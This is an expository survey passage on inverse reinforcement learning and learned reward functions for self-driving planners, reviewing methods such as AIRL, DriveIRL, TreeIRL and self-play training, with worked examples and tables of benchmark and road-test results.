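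Wu and colleagues reduce this bias by dividing the space of feature values into bins and resampling the candidates so that each bin holds roughly the same number. They applied the method to roundabouts, training on 80 recordings of free driving and 150 pairs of interacting cars. Any set of candidates still depends on which features and bins the designer chooses.

Candidates can also be too smooth. Recorded positions are noisy, and if the recording has more jerk than every candidate, the gradient for jerk is positive at every step and the model learns to reward jerky driving. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues replaced each recording with a smooth curve of the same kind as the candidates. This may also remove real differences in how smoothly people drive.

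### Neural-network rewards and adversarial training

A designer who doesn't know which features matter can replace the weighted sum with a neural network. Training still raises the reward of recorded trajectories and lowers that of the alternatives in proportion to their probability. Guided cost learning, from 2016, takes the alternatives from a policy trained alongside the reward. The policy produces some trajectories too often and others too rarely, so the method reweights the samples. It also trains the policy for only a few iterations after each change to the reward, because training it fully each time would take too long.

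A neural network can represent preferences that a weighted sum can't, but it also allows more reward functions to fit the same recordings. Huang and colleagues kept a linear reward because they expected a network to be harder to interpret and to generalise less well.

Adversarial methods replace the comparison of features with a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the expert's driving from the policy's. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the policy receives a higher reward when the discriminator gives its driving a higher probability of coming from the expert. If an action in a given state makes up 3 percent of the expert's driving and 1 percent of the policy's, the best discriminator gives it a probability of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Once the policy matches the expert, every probability is 0.5 and the reward is the same everywhere, so GAIL produces a policy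 but no reward function that is useful after training.

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives the discriminator a structure from which a reward can be extracted:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here g is the reward and h is a learned potential. When the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5, so f must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probability. For an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model, with predictable transitions, that logarithm is

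$$\log\pi(a\mid s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where V is the expected return from each state, including a bonus for randomness in the driver's choices. The two expressions have the same form, so g can learn the reward while h absorbs the shaping term.

The proof assumes predictable transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. If g could also depend on the action, it could represent all of f and leave h unused. Unpredictable drivers violate the first condition, and a penalty for sudden steering generally violates the second. According to Rawat and Rust, the separation is then only approximate. AIRL's best-known demonstration used a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs. A policy trained with GAIL failed completely, whereas AIRL's reward let the robot learn a new way of crawling. This shows that the idea can work when the body changes, but it provides little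 evidence about rewards learned among unpredictable drivers.

### What each method needs

All of these methods need demonstrations, and the number depends on how flexible the reward is. Huang and colleagues used less than three minutes of driving per person for a reward with eight features. At the other extreme, a route-planning reward for Google Maps had 360 million parameters and learned from 110 million trips. The other requirements differ more:

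| Method | Form of the reward | Source of alternatives | Assumption about the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning | Weighted features | Policies trained in a simulator | Drives optimally on average |
| Maximum entropy over candidates | Weighted features | A sampler and a traffic model | Chooses better trajectories exponentially more often |
| Guided cost learning | Neural network | A policy trained with the reward | Chooses better trajectories exponentially more often |
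| AIRL | Neural network and a potential | A policy trained with the reward | Chooses actions by the maximum-entropy model |

The exponential assumption implies that drivers make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This seems plausible for a driver choosing between two gaps in traffic, but less so for one looking at a phone, who may miss a stationary lorry as easily as a small drift in the lane. The model can fit this behaviour only by lowering the penalty for hitting lorries.

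Most methods also assume that the driver knows what will happen. Huang and colleagues, for example, assume that drivers accurately predict how others will react. Suppose a driver turns left in front of a motorcycle hidden behind a van, believing that the road is clear. If the recording shows the motorcycle, the method infers that the driver is willing to take risks. Rawat and Rust note that methods without an explicit traffic model make the same assumption implicitly. They also argue that people can't be perfect optimisers, since chess programs beat every human player, and they find little work on separating bad decisions from false beliefs.

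Wu and colleagues fit one reward to all drivers and describe it as essentially an average. Huang and colleagues fit a separate reward to each driver, which modelled individual behaviour better but leaves less data for each set of weights.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Recent work accepts that several rewards will always fit the recorded behavior and studies what a planner should do about it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider three models of the expert: one who is exactly optimal, one who follows the maximum-entropy model, and one who picks each action with probability exponential in its value, where that value assumes every later action is optimal. Under all three models, even unlimited recordings don't identify the reward, and the set of rewards that fit is unbounded.

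Most IRL methods pick one reward from this set more or less arbitrarily, which Lazzati and Metelli consider too optimistic in new conditions. A planner could instead minimise its loss under the worst reward in the set, but this can be overcautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli propose minimising the average loss over the set. Because returns are linear in the reward, the planner only has to maximise the set's average reward, or centroid, for which they derive a formula.

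The average depends on how one limits and weights the set. In the three-trajectory example, fixing the progress weight at 1 and averaging the braking weights evenly from −2 to −0.25 gives −1.125. Fixing the braking weight at −1 instead allows progress weights from 0.5 to 4. Their average is 2.25, which is equivalent to a braking weight of −0.44. Both calculations weight their range evenly, but the first penalises braking more than twice as much as the second. Lazzati and Metelli show a related bias in the popular choice of giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, which favours some policies over others. They construct weightings without that bias, but the evidence for their method so far consists of proofs and numerical simulations with finite sets of states and actions.

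Some predictions don't depend on which reward is chosen. For instance, (1.0, 0.2) scores higher than (1.0, 0.4) under every braking weight between −2 and −0.25. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 that identifies questions about new conditions with the same answer under all the remaining rewards.

Bayesian IRL keeps a probability distribution over rewards, so a planner can be more careful where plausible rewards differ. Earlier versions could handle only small problems. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) made the approach faster by learning a distribution over the best achievable return from each action. Calculating the reward from these returns takes one step, whereas calculating the returns from a reward requires solving the whole driving task. They tested the method on several simulated tasks, including motorway driving,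 and used the uncertainty to choose which demonstration to request next.

A distribution over rewards still needs a prior, an initial judgement of how plausible each reward is. In the four-candidate scene, recordings of safe drivers make small collision penalties unlikely, but the probability of the recorded choice hardly changes between a penalty of 20 and one of 2,000. Within that range, the prior determines how heavily the planner penalizes a crash.

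## Learned rewards in driving planners: results and failures

Ranking candidate trajectories is a narrow task for a learned reward, because engineers can remove dangerous options first. The reward then has to favour the trajectory a person would choose, and recordings of motorway traffic are a simple way to test this.

### Separate rewards for separate drivers

Huang and colleagues used recordings of a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 during the morning rush. Their reward has eight features: speed, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration, jerk, closeness to the car in front, closeness of the car behind, collisions, and how much braking a manoeuvre forces on other drivers. The collision weight is fixed, and the other weights are fitted separately for each driver. For one driver, whose weights favoured speed over comfort, the fitted reward assigned a probability of nearly 75 percent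 to overtaking on the right, which the driver did.

The test covered 100 drivers, half of whom changed lanes. The error in the table is the distance between the car's actual position after five seconds and the position the model predicted.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Learned reward, separate weights for each driver | 2.07 m |
| Learned reward, one set of weights for everyone | 2.68 m |
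| Hand-written rules for following and changing lanes | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The comparison favours the learned rewards, because their error is measured on the closest of their three most probable trajectories, while each of the other two models is scored on a single trajectory. The learned rewards also relied on the recorded movements of the surrounding cars, which a planner on the road would have to predict. When predicted movements replaced the recorded ones, the error rose to 2.32 metres with separate weights and 2.72 metres with shared weights.

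The test probably also overstates the advantage of separate weights. Each drive lasted only 50 to 70 seconds, so its 50 five-second clips must overlap, with neighbouring clips sharing roughly four seconds. Huang and colleagues split the clips at random between training and testing, so each driver's own weights were tested on manoeuvres that were mostly in the training data. The shared weights, by contrast, came from only 20 vehicles.

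The feature for other drivers' braking mattered most with shared weights, where removing it raised the error from 2.68 to 3.41 metres. This is some evidence that drivers avoid making others brake, a preference that few hand-written driving rewards include.

### Baidu's ranking method

Companies have used learned rewards mainly to avoid tuning weights by hand. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Xia et al., 2018) describes a system for Apollo, Baidu's driving platform. It learns the reward for the part of the planner that chooses the car's speed along a given path. For each recorded scene, the system generates random trajectories and adjusts the reward until the human driver's trajectory ranks above them. This takes less computation than training a new policy after every change to the reward.

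The system compares trajectories only within the same scene. Suppose that in a traffic jam the human drives at 5 metres per second and the random alternative goes at 8, while on a motorway the human drives at 28 and the alternative goes at 31. The human is slower in both scenes. But if we pool the four trajectories, no single speed threshold separates the human ones from the random ones, because the human on the motorway is faster than the random alternative in the jam. Fan and colleagues call this background shifting.

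Fan and colleagues started with over 1,000 hours of expert driving and tested the result in more than 3,400 simulated cases. They compared their ranking method with one that learned a reward from pooled scenes by training a network to tell human trajectories from random ones. Neither reward led to any collisions, but the ranking method kept forward jerk within its limit 98 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the pooled method. Cars with the tuned reward also drove more than 25,000 miles on roads in under four months. The study gives no takeover rate for those miles and no comparison with a hand-tuned reward, so it shows that the method is practical but not that it produces better driving than hand-tuning.

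### DriveIRL

The self-driving company Motional gave its learned reward more to decide. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe DriveIRL, which they call the first planner to use IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic. It works in three steps:

1. A hand-written generator produces 50 to 150 candidates. Each follows the route with a constant acceleration, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to a moderate acceleration of 1.5 m/s².
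2. An optional safety filter removes candidates that could lead to a collision.
3. A neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

The filter assumes that every other vehicle brakes hard at once, at 3.5 m/s². The car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the distance to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres, the filter rejects the candidate.

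The scorer is small, with about 88,700 parameters. Its inputs describe time to collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, jerk, sideways acceleration, the speed limit, and how smoothly the candidate continues the car's recent motion. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained it with the maximum-entropy model on part of a 556-hour set of expert driving in Las Vegas. In each scene, they treated the candidate closest to the expert's trajectory as the correct answer.

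Most of these scenes are easy, so the training loss multiplies each scene's contribution by (1 − P)², where P is the probability the scorer assigns to the correct candidate. A scene with P = 0.9 keeps 1 percent of its usual weight, and a scene with P = 0.1 keeps 81 percent.

In 3,000 simulated test scenes, DriveIRL hit the vehicle ahead 0.3 percent of the time without the filter and 0.1 percent with it, compared with 0.5 percent for the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula. DriveIRL also stayed much closer to the expert's path, with an average error of 2.4 compared with 4.5 for the formula (in metres, plus a penalty for differences in heading). But the formula gave a more comfortable ride by the study's measure.

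Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles on the Las Vegas Strip, and the safety driver took over twice because of how it behaved. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the test rules required it, such as in construction zones. Two takeovers are too few to show that the filter helped. Even if it made no difference, the car would have had about a 21 percent chance of driving 6.9 miles without a takeover caused by its behavior.

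### TreeIRL

Motional's later planner, *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), keeps the learned scorer but replaces the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. The search looks for candidates that suit the situation, planning eight seconds ahead in half-second steps and choosing one of five jerk values at each step. That gives about 150 billion (5¹⁶) possible plans, so the search can try only a tiny fraction of them.

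In each round, the search follows a promising or rarely tried sequence of actions until it reaches a new state. It completes the plan with the Intelligent Driver Model, adds up the rewards, and updates its estimate for every action along the way. After 400 rounds, it passes 100 plans to the scorer, starting with the branches it visited most. This takes about 10 milliseconds on a laptop.

The reward inside the search is written by hand. Before scaling, its main costs per step are:

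$$0.05\,j^2 + 0.2\,a^2 + 0.1\,|v_{\text{limit}} - v| + 10\,(v - v_{\text{lead}})^2\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{collision}}$$

where j is jerk, a is acceleration, v is the car's speed and v_lead is the speed of the vehicle ahead. Other terms penalise running past a red light, coming within 2 metres of an obstacle and stopping too far back. Driving 5 metres per second below the limit for all 16 steps costs 8 points, as much as one step of collision at a speed difference of 0.9 metres per second. The search will therefore slow down to avoid almost any collision that it predicts. But it considers only the most likely future for each vehicle, so a cut-in with a 20 percent chance may cost nothing.

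This hand-written reward determines whether the car should stop, slow down or keep going. The learned scorer then picks the most human-like way to do it, such as braking gradually instead of abruptly. Tomov and colleagues trained the scorer on 1,360 hours of expert driving.

The comparison covers TreeIRL, DriveIRL and TreeIRL's search alone, which follows its own best plan without a learned scorer. The simulations used log replay. The comfort column gives the share of hard cut-ins in which the car stayed within limits taken from expert driving.

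| Planner | Collisions, all 7,051 scenes | Collisions, 134 hard cut-ins | Comfort, hard cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 1% | 34% | 86% |
| DriveIRL with filter | 1% | 16% | 75% |
| Search alone | 1% | 31% | 84% |
| TreeIRL | 1% | 19% | 87% |

The Intelligent Driver Model collided in 2 percent of all scenes, and a planner trained by imitation collided in 5 percent. The collision rate in cut-ins is more informative, because a planner can collide in 1 percent of scenes overall but in a third of the hard ones. Adding the learned scorer to the search reduced collisions in cut-ins from 31 to 19 percent, so the scorer improved safety as well as comfort.

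The four planners then drove a total of 536 miles in Las Vegas. The counts below are calculated from the published miles per event. Some takeovers had none of the three listed causes.

| Planner | Miles | Safety takeovers | Vehicle ahead | Cut-ins | Traffic lights | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 64 | 45 | 25 | 12 | 8 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 88 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6.8 |
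| Search alone | 116 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 7.7 |
| TreeIRL | 268 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17.9 |

DriveIRL needed so many takeovers mainly because it braked too late or too gently for vehicles ahead or cutting in. The filter fixed most of this. It helped much less at traffic lights, where takeovers fell only from one every 8 miles to one every 13, because the version published in 2022 checks only the distance to the vehicle ahead.

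In road tests, TreeIRL improved on DriveIRL about twelvefold when all safety takeovers are counted. Tomov and colleagues describe the improvement in safety as about two orders of magnitude, but that fits only the takeovers for a vehicle ahead, of which TreeIRL had none. Even that result is uncertain, because a planner that needed such a takeover every 90 miles on average would still have a 5 percent chance of driving 268 miles without one. Safety drivers also took over whenever the car seemed unsafe, and later simulations showed that many of those situations would not have ended in a collision.

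These results cover a small part of driving. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed lane changes from DriveIRL's training data because they mainly wanted it to learn adaptive cruise control (following the vehicle ahead at a suitable distance). TreeIRL plans only the car's speed along the centre of its lane. Neither study reports results for a left turn across oncoming traffic.

### Dangers that experts avoid

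Expert drivers rarely get into dangerous situations, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover from them. In DriveIRL's data, the car followed another vehicle with a gap of less than 1.7 seconds in only 6 percent of scenes, and the experts in the test set never collided.

The scorer can still learn to avoid crashes from candidates that collide, but only if one of its inputs identifies them. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed time to collision from the inputs, the collision rate rose from 0.1 to 5.5 percent. Time to collision depends on a prediction of where other vehicles will go, so if the prediction misses a cut-in, the candidate that leads to a crash looks as safe as the rest.

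Training on the recordings can even make the scorer favour a crash. Suppose an expert stops 1.5 metres behind a lorry, and the candidate closest to the expert's trajectory goes 2 metres further. That candidate hits the lorry, but the training data would label it as correct. When Phan-Minh and colleagues left such unsafe candidates in, collisions rose from 0.1 to 3.6 percent.

They also had to teach the planner to recover from its own errors. An expert seldom drifts 80 centimetres off course, but a car that follows a plan imperfectly may do so often. During training they randomly shifted the car's starting position, heading and speed. Without these shifts, the share of scenes in which the car came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead rose from 1.5 to 5.5 percent. Repeating rare scenes more often did not help the full system, probably because the training loss already gave those scenes more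 weight.

### No acceptable candidate

A scorer has to select a candidate even if all of them are bad. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and another car cuts in 8 metres ahead at the same speed. DriveIRL's filter assumes that the other car is about to brake hard, so it passes only candidates that brake at about 2.3 m/s² or more from the start. A human driver would probably ease off the accelerator and let the gap grow, but the filter rejects that option.

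This fits the road results. The test team noted slow driving 31 times in 88 miles with the filter and 11 times in 64 miles without it. It also recorded uncomfortable driving about once a mile with the filter, the worst rate of the four planners. Tomov and colleagues report that sometimes all of the generator's candidates were inappropriate, and that the filter could reject every candidate.

An average can hide gaps in the candidates' coverage. In the 2022 study, the candidate closest to the expert's path was only about 0.3 metres away on average over six seconds, but there were gaps in unusual scenes, where the choice of candidate matters most. These gaps also affect training, because the closest candidate counts as the correct answer even when it is nothing like the expert's driving.

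TreeIRL's search reduces the problem by concentrating on candidate trajectories that suit the scene, but the learned scorer can then no longer correct a wrong decision by the search. For example, if the hand-written reward favours stopping, most of the candidates the scorer receives will be different ways to stop.

### Experts who react to later events

A recorded trajectory includes the expert's reactions to events that happened after the plan began. For example, an expert waiting at a red light drives off when it turns green three seconds later. The training data pairs the scene at the red light with a trajectory that starts moving after three seconds. In another recording, the light stays red and the expert doesn't move. The two scenes look identical at the start, so nothing in the inputs can explain the different choices, and the scorer may learn that people set off from red lights.

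Tomov and colleagues give this example and another in which a stationary vehicle ahead starts moving. They found that such scenes could make training collapse onto one kind of behaviour, so they gave later parts of the trajectory exponentially less weight when choosing the correct candidate. If the weight halved every second, for instance, a difference four seconds ahead would count one-sixteenth as much as one now. The car replans several times a second, so it can respond when the light turns green.

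This reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. It also gives less weight to foresight that the planner should copy, such as slowing down early for a queue. Leaving out scenes in which the expert's behaviour depends on a later event would be cleaner, though someone would have to identify them.

### Mixed drivers, poor drivers and other cities

A single reward fitted to many drivers may not describe any of them. Suppose half of the drivers keep a one-second gap and the other half keep three seconds. The candidates have gaps of one, two and three seconds, and the size of the gap is the only feature. The average gap is two seconds, which the maximum-entropy model reproduces with a weight of zero. The fitted reward is then the same for all three gaps, although every driver has a clear preference. The model also assigns a probability of one-third to the two-second gap, which no driver keeps.

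Separate weights avoid this, as in the motorway study, but a company then has to choose one driving style for its cars or ask each passenger which style they prefer. Motional avoided part of the problem by recording its own expert drivers.

None of these studies tested deliberately poor demonstrations. The Baidu method assumes only that people drive better than most random trajectories, which is true of almost any licensed driver, so it can't distinguish good drivers from bad ones. A habitual tailgater will also outrank random trajectories that swerve or stop for no reason, and a reward learned from that driver will favor short following distances.

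Learned rewards also depend on where the driving was recorded. DriveIRL's scenes come from the Las Vegas Strip, where the speed limit was about 15 metres per second, and the car exceeded 9.6 metres per second in only 18 percent of them. One of the scorer's inputs is a flag for a vehicle within 20 metres. The same flag gives two seconds' warning at 10 metres per second but only 0.8 seconds on a road where traffic moves at 25 metres per second.

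Drivers also go slowly for different reasons. On the Las Vegas Strip the reason is usually congestion, whereas on a residential street the driver may be watching for children between parked cars. If the inputs include the traffic but not the parked cars, the reward can't distinguish the two cases. All the reported tests of DriveIRL and TreeIRL took place in the Las Vegas area. nuPlan also has recordings from three other cities, so a natural next experiment would be to train in one city and test in another.

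### Checking a reward without the true one

A human driver's true reward is unknown, so researchers usually test a learned reward by how well it predicts drives that were not in the training data. This is a useful first test, especially if they hold out whole drivers or cities and not just random clips. However, rewards that predict the same choices can still differ in how they rank situations that drivers avoid.

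Knox and colleagues' preference checks can test a reward in those situations. An engineer can add made-up candidates to a recorded scene, such as one that waits for a gap and one that turns into the path of a motorcycle, and compare their scores. The engineer can then increase the dangerous candidate's progress until the ranking reverses, which shows how much extra progress outweighs a crash under the reward. This doesn't require knowing the true reward, only pairs that everyone would rank the same way. A neural network may give unreliable scores to candidates unlike any in its training data, but it is useful to find that out before the car is on a road.

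Researchers can also choose a reward, simulate a driver who follows it, and check whether their method recovers it. Failure would show that the method doesn't work even under ideal conditions, but success is less informative because real drivers may not choose the way the simulation assumes.

Road tests measure the complete system, so a good result may be due to the filter or the candidates. TreeIRL and the search alone differ mainly in the learned scorer, so comparing them helps isolate its effect. With the scorer, miles per safety takeover rose from 7.7 to 17.9. This supports using the learned reward to score candidates, but it doesn't show that the reward would be safe to maximise without the search.

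Huang and colleagues make the same distinction. Their reward ranks a limited set of smooth trajectories, and they leave open whether it could be used to train a policy with reinforcement learning. A policy can try behaviour that no trajectory generator would propose, including behaviour that the reward scores too highly.

### Reward models fitted to a simulator's score

In *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016) alternated between inferring a reward and training a driving policy on it. In a simple simulation, the trained car changed lanes without collisions.

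In *IRL-VLA*, Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to plan trajectories from camera images. They first trained it to imitate human driving, then improved it with PPO. The rewards came from a second network, the reward model, which predicts how a trajectory would score on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on nuPlan recordings. NAVSIM's score combines hand-written measures such as collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The reward model can estimate these much faster than a simulator that has to produce realistic camera images.

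The reward model learned to predict the scores a simulator had given to trajectories, rather than human choices, so despite its name the method is not IRL in the strict sense. At best, the model reproduces the simulator's hand-written scoring formula, including its omissions.

The table compares the policy before and after reinforcement learning. All the figures come from the benchmark, not the reward model, and higher is better.

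| Measure | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Progress | 83.9 | 96.2 |
| No at-fault collision | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| Staying on the road | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Time to collision | 97.1 | 96.2 |

The policy made much more progress but became slightly less safe, possibly because of how the reward combines its measures. The benchmark, like nuPlan, multiplies the whole score by the collision measure, while the formula Jiang and colleagues give for the training reward adds the measures together. If its eight measures had equal weights, an otherwise perfect drive with a crash would still score 7/8. The change in collisions is small, though, at about two of the 136 test scenes.

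A policy can also exploit a reward model by finding trajectories that the model wrongly scores highly. The clearest sign would be a predicted score that keeps rising while the simulator's score falls. Jiang and colleagues don't report that comparison, but they did test three weights for an imitation term that kept the policy close to human driving. The total score started at 74.4 and ended at 73.9 with a weight of 1, 74.9 with 0.5 and 73.4 with 0.1. The lowest weight left the policy freest to follow the reward model and gave the worst score, which is consistent with exploitation. But the highest weight also lowered the score, so unstable training could explain the results equally well.

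Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, trained a vision-language model to judge trajectories from a camera image. It gives seven scores, whose training labels come from three sources:

| Scores | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| Collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision, comfort | NAVSIM's hand-written formulas |
| Following the navigation command | Sideways distance from the end of the human driver's trajectory |
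| Obeying red lights and solid lines | The judgement of a larger vision-language model |

Only the navigation score uses human driving as its standard. It is not IRL, because it measures whether a trajectory ended near the recorded one and doesn't infer the driver's reasons for choosing that path. The dataset addresses one weakness of human recordings by including many bad trajectories, so the model is trained on examples of collisions and traffic violations.

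On 5,000 test samples, the model was right about collisions 81 percent of the time and about traffic rules 98 percent of the time. If the test labels come from the same larger model as the training labels, the traffic-rule figure measures agreement with that model, not with the law.

Even so, the rewards improved three policies that had first learned by imitation, raising their scores on an earlier version of NAVSIM by 1.2 to 1.6 points under the benchmark's own formulas. A reward that is often wrong can help if its errors are scattered, because they partly cancel out over many trajectories.

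Errors that a policy can learn to exploit are more dangerous. Suppose a policy proposes ten trajectories, five of which would cause a crash, and the reward model independently has a 20 percent chance of missing each crash. It then has a 67 percent chance of rating at least one of the five as safe. If that trajectory also makes the most progress, training will reinforce it. Chen and colleagues could measure this by scoring the trained policy's trajectories with both the reward model and the simulator, then comparing the error rate with the 19 percent on the original test samples.

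## Training with and without demonstrations, and combinations of the methods

DriveReward improved policies that had already learned to copy human drivers. Several recent systems skip this imitation step and train policies from random weights using a designed reward. Some of these policies now outscore recorded human driving on standard benchmarks.

### Self-play without human driving

The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025. It trains by self-play on synthetic maps under randomly varied conditions. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a newer self-play simulator, calls this kind of training an automatic curriculum. At first every car drives badly. As the policy improves, the surrounding traffic also drives better, and the interactions get harder without a designer having to order them by difficulty.

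According to Sisask et al., GIGAFLOW's cars drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and as many as one per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. GIGAFLOW's count is stricter than a count of police reports. But the other cars in its test were trained through the same self-play, so the result shows that they can avoid one another and is much weaker evidence of how they would fare among people.

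Sisask et al. worked towards reproducing GIGAFLOW with PufferDrive, an open software library, but their policies performed worse than GIGAFLOW's. They had made major changes to the training because they eventually want to deploy a car in Tartu, Estonia, so the weaker performance isn't evidence against the original result. It suggests, though, that the training method is not yet easy to reproduce.

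### A camera planner with a reinforcement-learned teacher

GIGAFLOW's approach relies on generating simulated experience very quickly, which is much harder with camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) calls direct self-play from images prohibitively inefficient, because running and updating a large vision network at every step takes too much compute. It instead trains a teacher on the exact positions of nearby vehicles, then lets a camera policy drive while the teacher supplies the right response to each situation the camera policy gets into. Roach taught its camera-based policies in a similar way.

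In *DriveZero* (2026), a team at the carmaker Xiaomi EV applied the teacher idea on a larger scale. The teacher, DriveRL, is a network with 5.7 million parameters. PPO trained it from random weights in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, spread over 96 GPUs. Its reward at step t is

$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Big)$$

where h is a penalty for serious events such as collisions, d is 1 if such an event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and g is a one-time bonus for reaching the goal. The six factors q lie between 0 and 1 and rate safety, rule-following and comfort. A drive lasts at most 110 steps, so perfect scores throughout add up to 1. If all six factors are 0.9, the step earns only 53 percent of its maximum, and a single zero removes all of it.

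On nuPlan, DriveRL averaged a score of 93.01 over three sets of scenarios, each with replayed and reactive traffic. Adding a short search while driving raised this to 93.57. The search tries several actions, simulates a few steps after each, and departs from the policy's preferred action only if another looks better by a fixed margin. DriveRL scored higher than the recorded human trajectories in all six settings, though the human drivers were not trying to maximise nuPlan's score.

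The teacher never copies a human driver's actions, but its training still depends on recordings of human driving. The recordings supply the scenes, the pedestrians' movements and the training goals, which are points that the driver later passed through. On the road, the goals come from the planned route instead.

DriveZero, the camera planner, then learns from the teacher's trajectories. It proposes several trajectories for each scene, and training corrects only the one closest to the teacher's. A second part of the network ranks the proposals. DriveZero scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, the same as the human driver, and 95.3 with additional simulated data. The half-point difference is weak evidence of better driving, because the ranking part is trained on the kind of scores the benchmark uses.

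The more useful experiment kept the same student but compared training on the teacher's trajectories with training on human ones. The teacher's trajectories gave better results when the team also had the teacher drive to extra goals in the same scenes. These goals add variety that recordings cannot provide, so the comparison changes both the source and the variety of the trajectories. The gain may come from having more examples per scene rather than better ones.

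A teacher that sees exact positions can also mislead a student that sees only images. Suppose the teacher waits when a van hides an oncoming motorcycle and turns when the road behind the van is clear. The camera image is the same in both cases, so the student is trained to take two different actions for the same input. If the motorcycle is rarely there, the student may learn to turn, whereas a careful driver would edge forward to look.

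### CaRL against a planner that copies people

Jaeger and colleagues compared CaRL, trained on their reward for progress and survival, with Diffusion Planner, which learned to imitate recorded driving and was the best earlier learned planner on nuPlan. The table shows nuPlan's closed-loop scores. Diffusion Planner's scores were calculated from the published differences.

| Driver | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
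|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| Recorded human trajectories | 93.5 | 80.3 |

CaRL's lead is only 1.7 points in replayed traffic but 7.9 points when the other cars react. CaRL scores almost as well in reactive traffic as in replayed traffic, while Diffusion Planner loses points. Diffusion Planner's loss is smaller than that of the recorded human trajectories because it can replan.

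CaRL and Diffusion Planner were scored in the same way on the same scenarios, but their networks, training data and computing budgets differed, and CaRL had trained for 500 million steps in nuPlan's simulator. The comparison is therefore at least as much evidence for closed-loop training as for a designed reward. CaRL also ran ten times as fast.

Diffusion Planner copies trajectories without inferring a reward, and DriveZero's experiment with human trajectories also tested copying, so these results are not evidence against IRL. A planner such as TreeIRL, which uses human driving only to rank plans from a search, may have quite different weaknesses.

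### Conventions that self-play can't discover

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* points out that self-play has succeeded mostly in variants of zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, a player using an equilibrium strategy can expect at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent. Driving is not zero-sum, because everyone gains from avoiding a crash, and a strategy that works well with one set of drivers can fail with another.

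Suppose again that two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one. The reward is 1 for going first, 0.8 for waiting while the other goes, −10 for a collision, and 0 if both wait. "The car going uphill goes first" and "the car going downhill goes first" are both equilibria. A driver who drives uphill and downhill equally often averages 0.9 under either rule, so self-play could converge to either. If it converges to the uphill rule and local drivers follow the downhill rule, both cars go or both wait at every meeting, and the trained car averages −5.

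A small amount of human data can settle the choice. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) added it to PPO in a method called human-regularized PPO. In general form, such a method maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,D(\pi,\pi_{\text{human}})$$

where J is the expected return in self-play, D measures how far the policy's actions are from human ones, and λ sets how much that distance matters. Both rules in the example have the same J, so even a tiny λ makes the human one better. A large λ has a cost, because the policy then also copies human habits that the reward discourages, such as speeding. *TerraZero* objects that the method ties the policy to the recorded driving and keeps self-play from exploring freely beyond it.

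*SPACeR* (2025) uses a large traffic model trained on human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play. It reports results competitive with the best imitation-trained policies, but the method requires a second model during training. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) continues this line of work. All three add imitation to reinforcement learning by using recordings to measure how human-like a policy's driving is, while the designer still writes the reward for arriving safely. Inferring the reward instead would require explaining why people yield at the gap, which is harder and, for this purpose, probably unnecessary.

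### IRL-HC: demonstrations, hand-set weights and longer drives

A fair test of reward design, curricula and IRL would use one driving task and give each method the same network, simulator and computing time. Shen, Li and Lin (2022) come fairly close in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid-weight Trust-region Optimization and Curriculum Learning*. They trained every method for 24 hours and used the same form of deep Q-learning for most of them. Their method, IRL-HC, combines demonstrations with a hand-written reward and a curriculum. The demonstrations were 20,000 steps of driving by a planning algorithm, not a person.

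They began with apprenticeship learning and found that it almost ignored collisions:

| Feature | Expert's total | Random policy's total | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on the left | 139.14 | 40.31 | 0.113 |
| Distance in front | 369.50 | 216.06 | 0.184 |
| Distance on the right | 25.84 | 142.87 | −0.124 |
| Collision | 0 | 0.005 | −0.00000534 |

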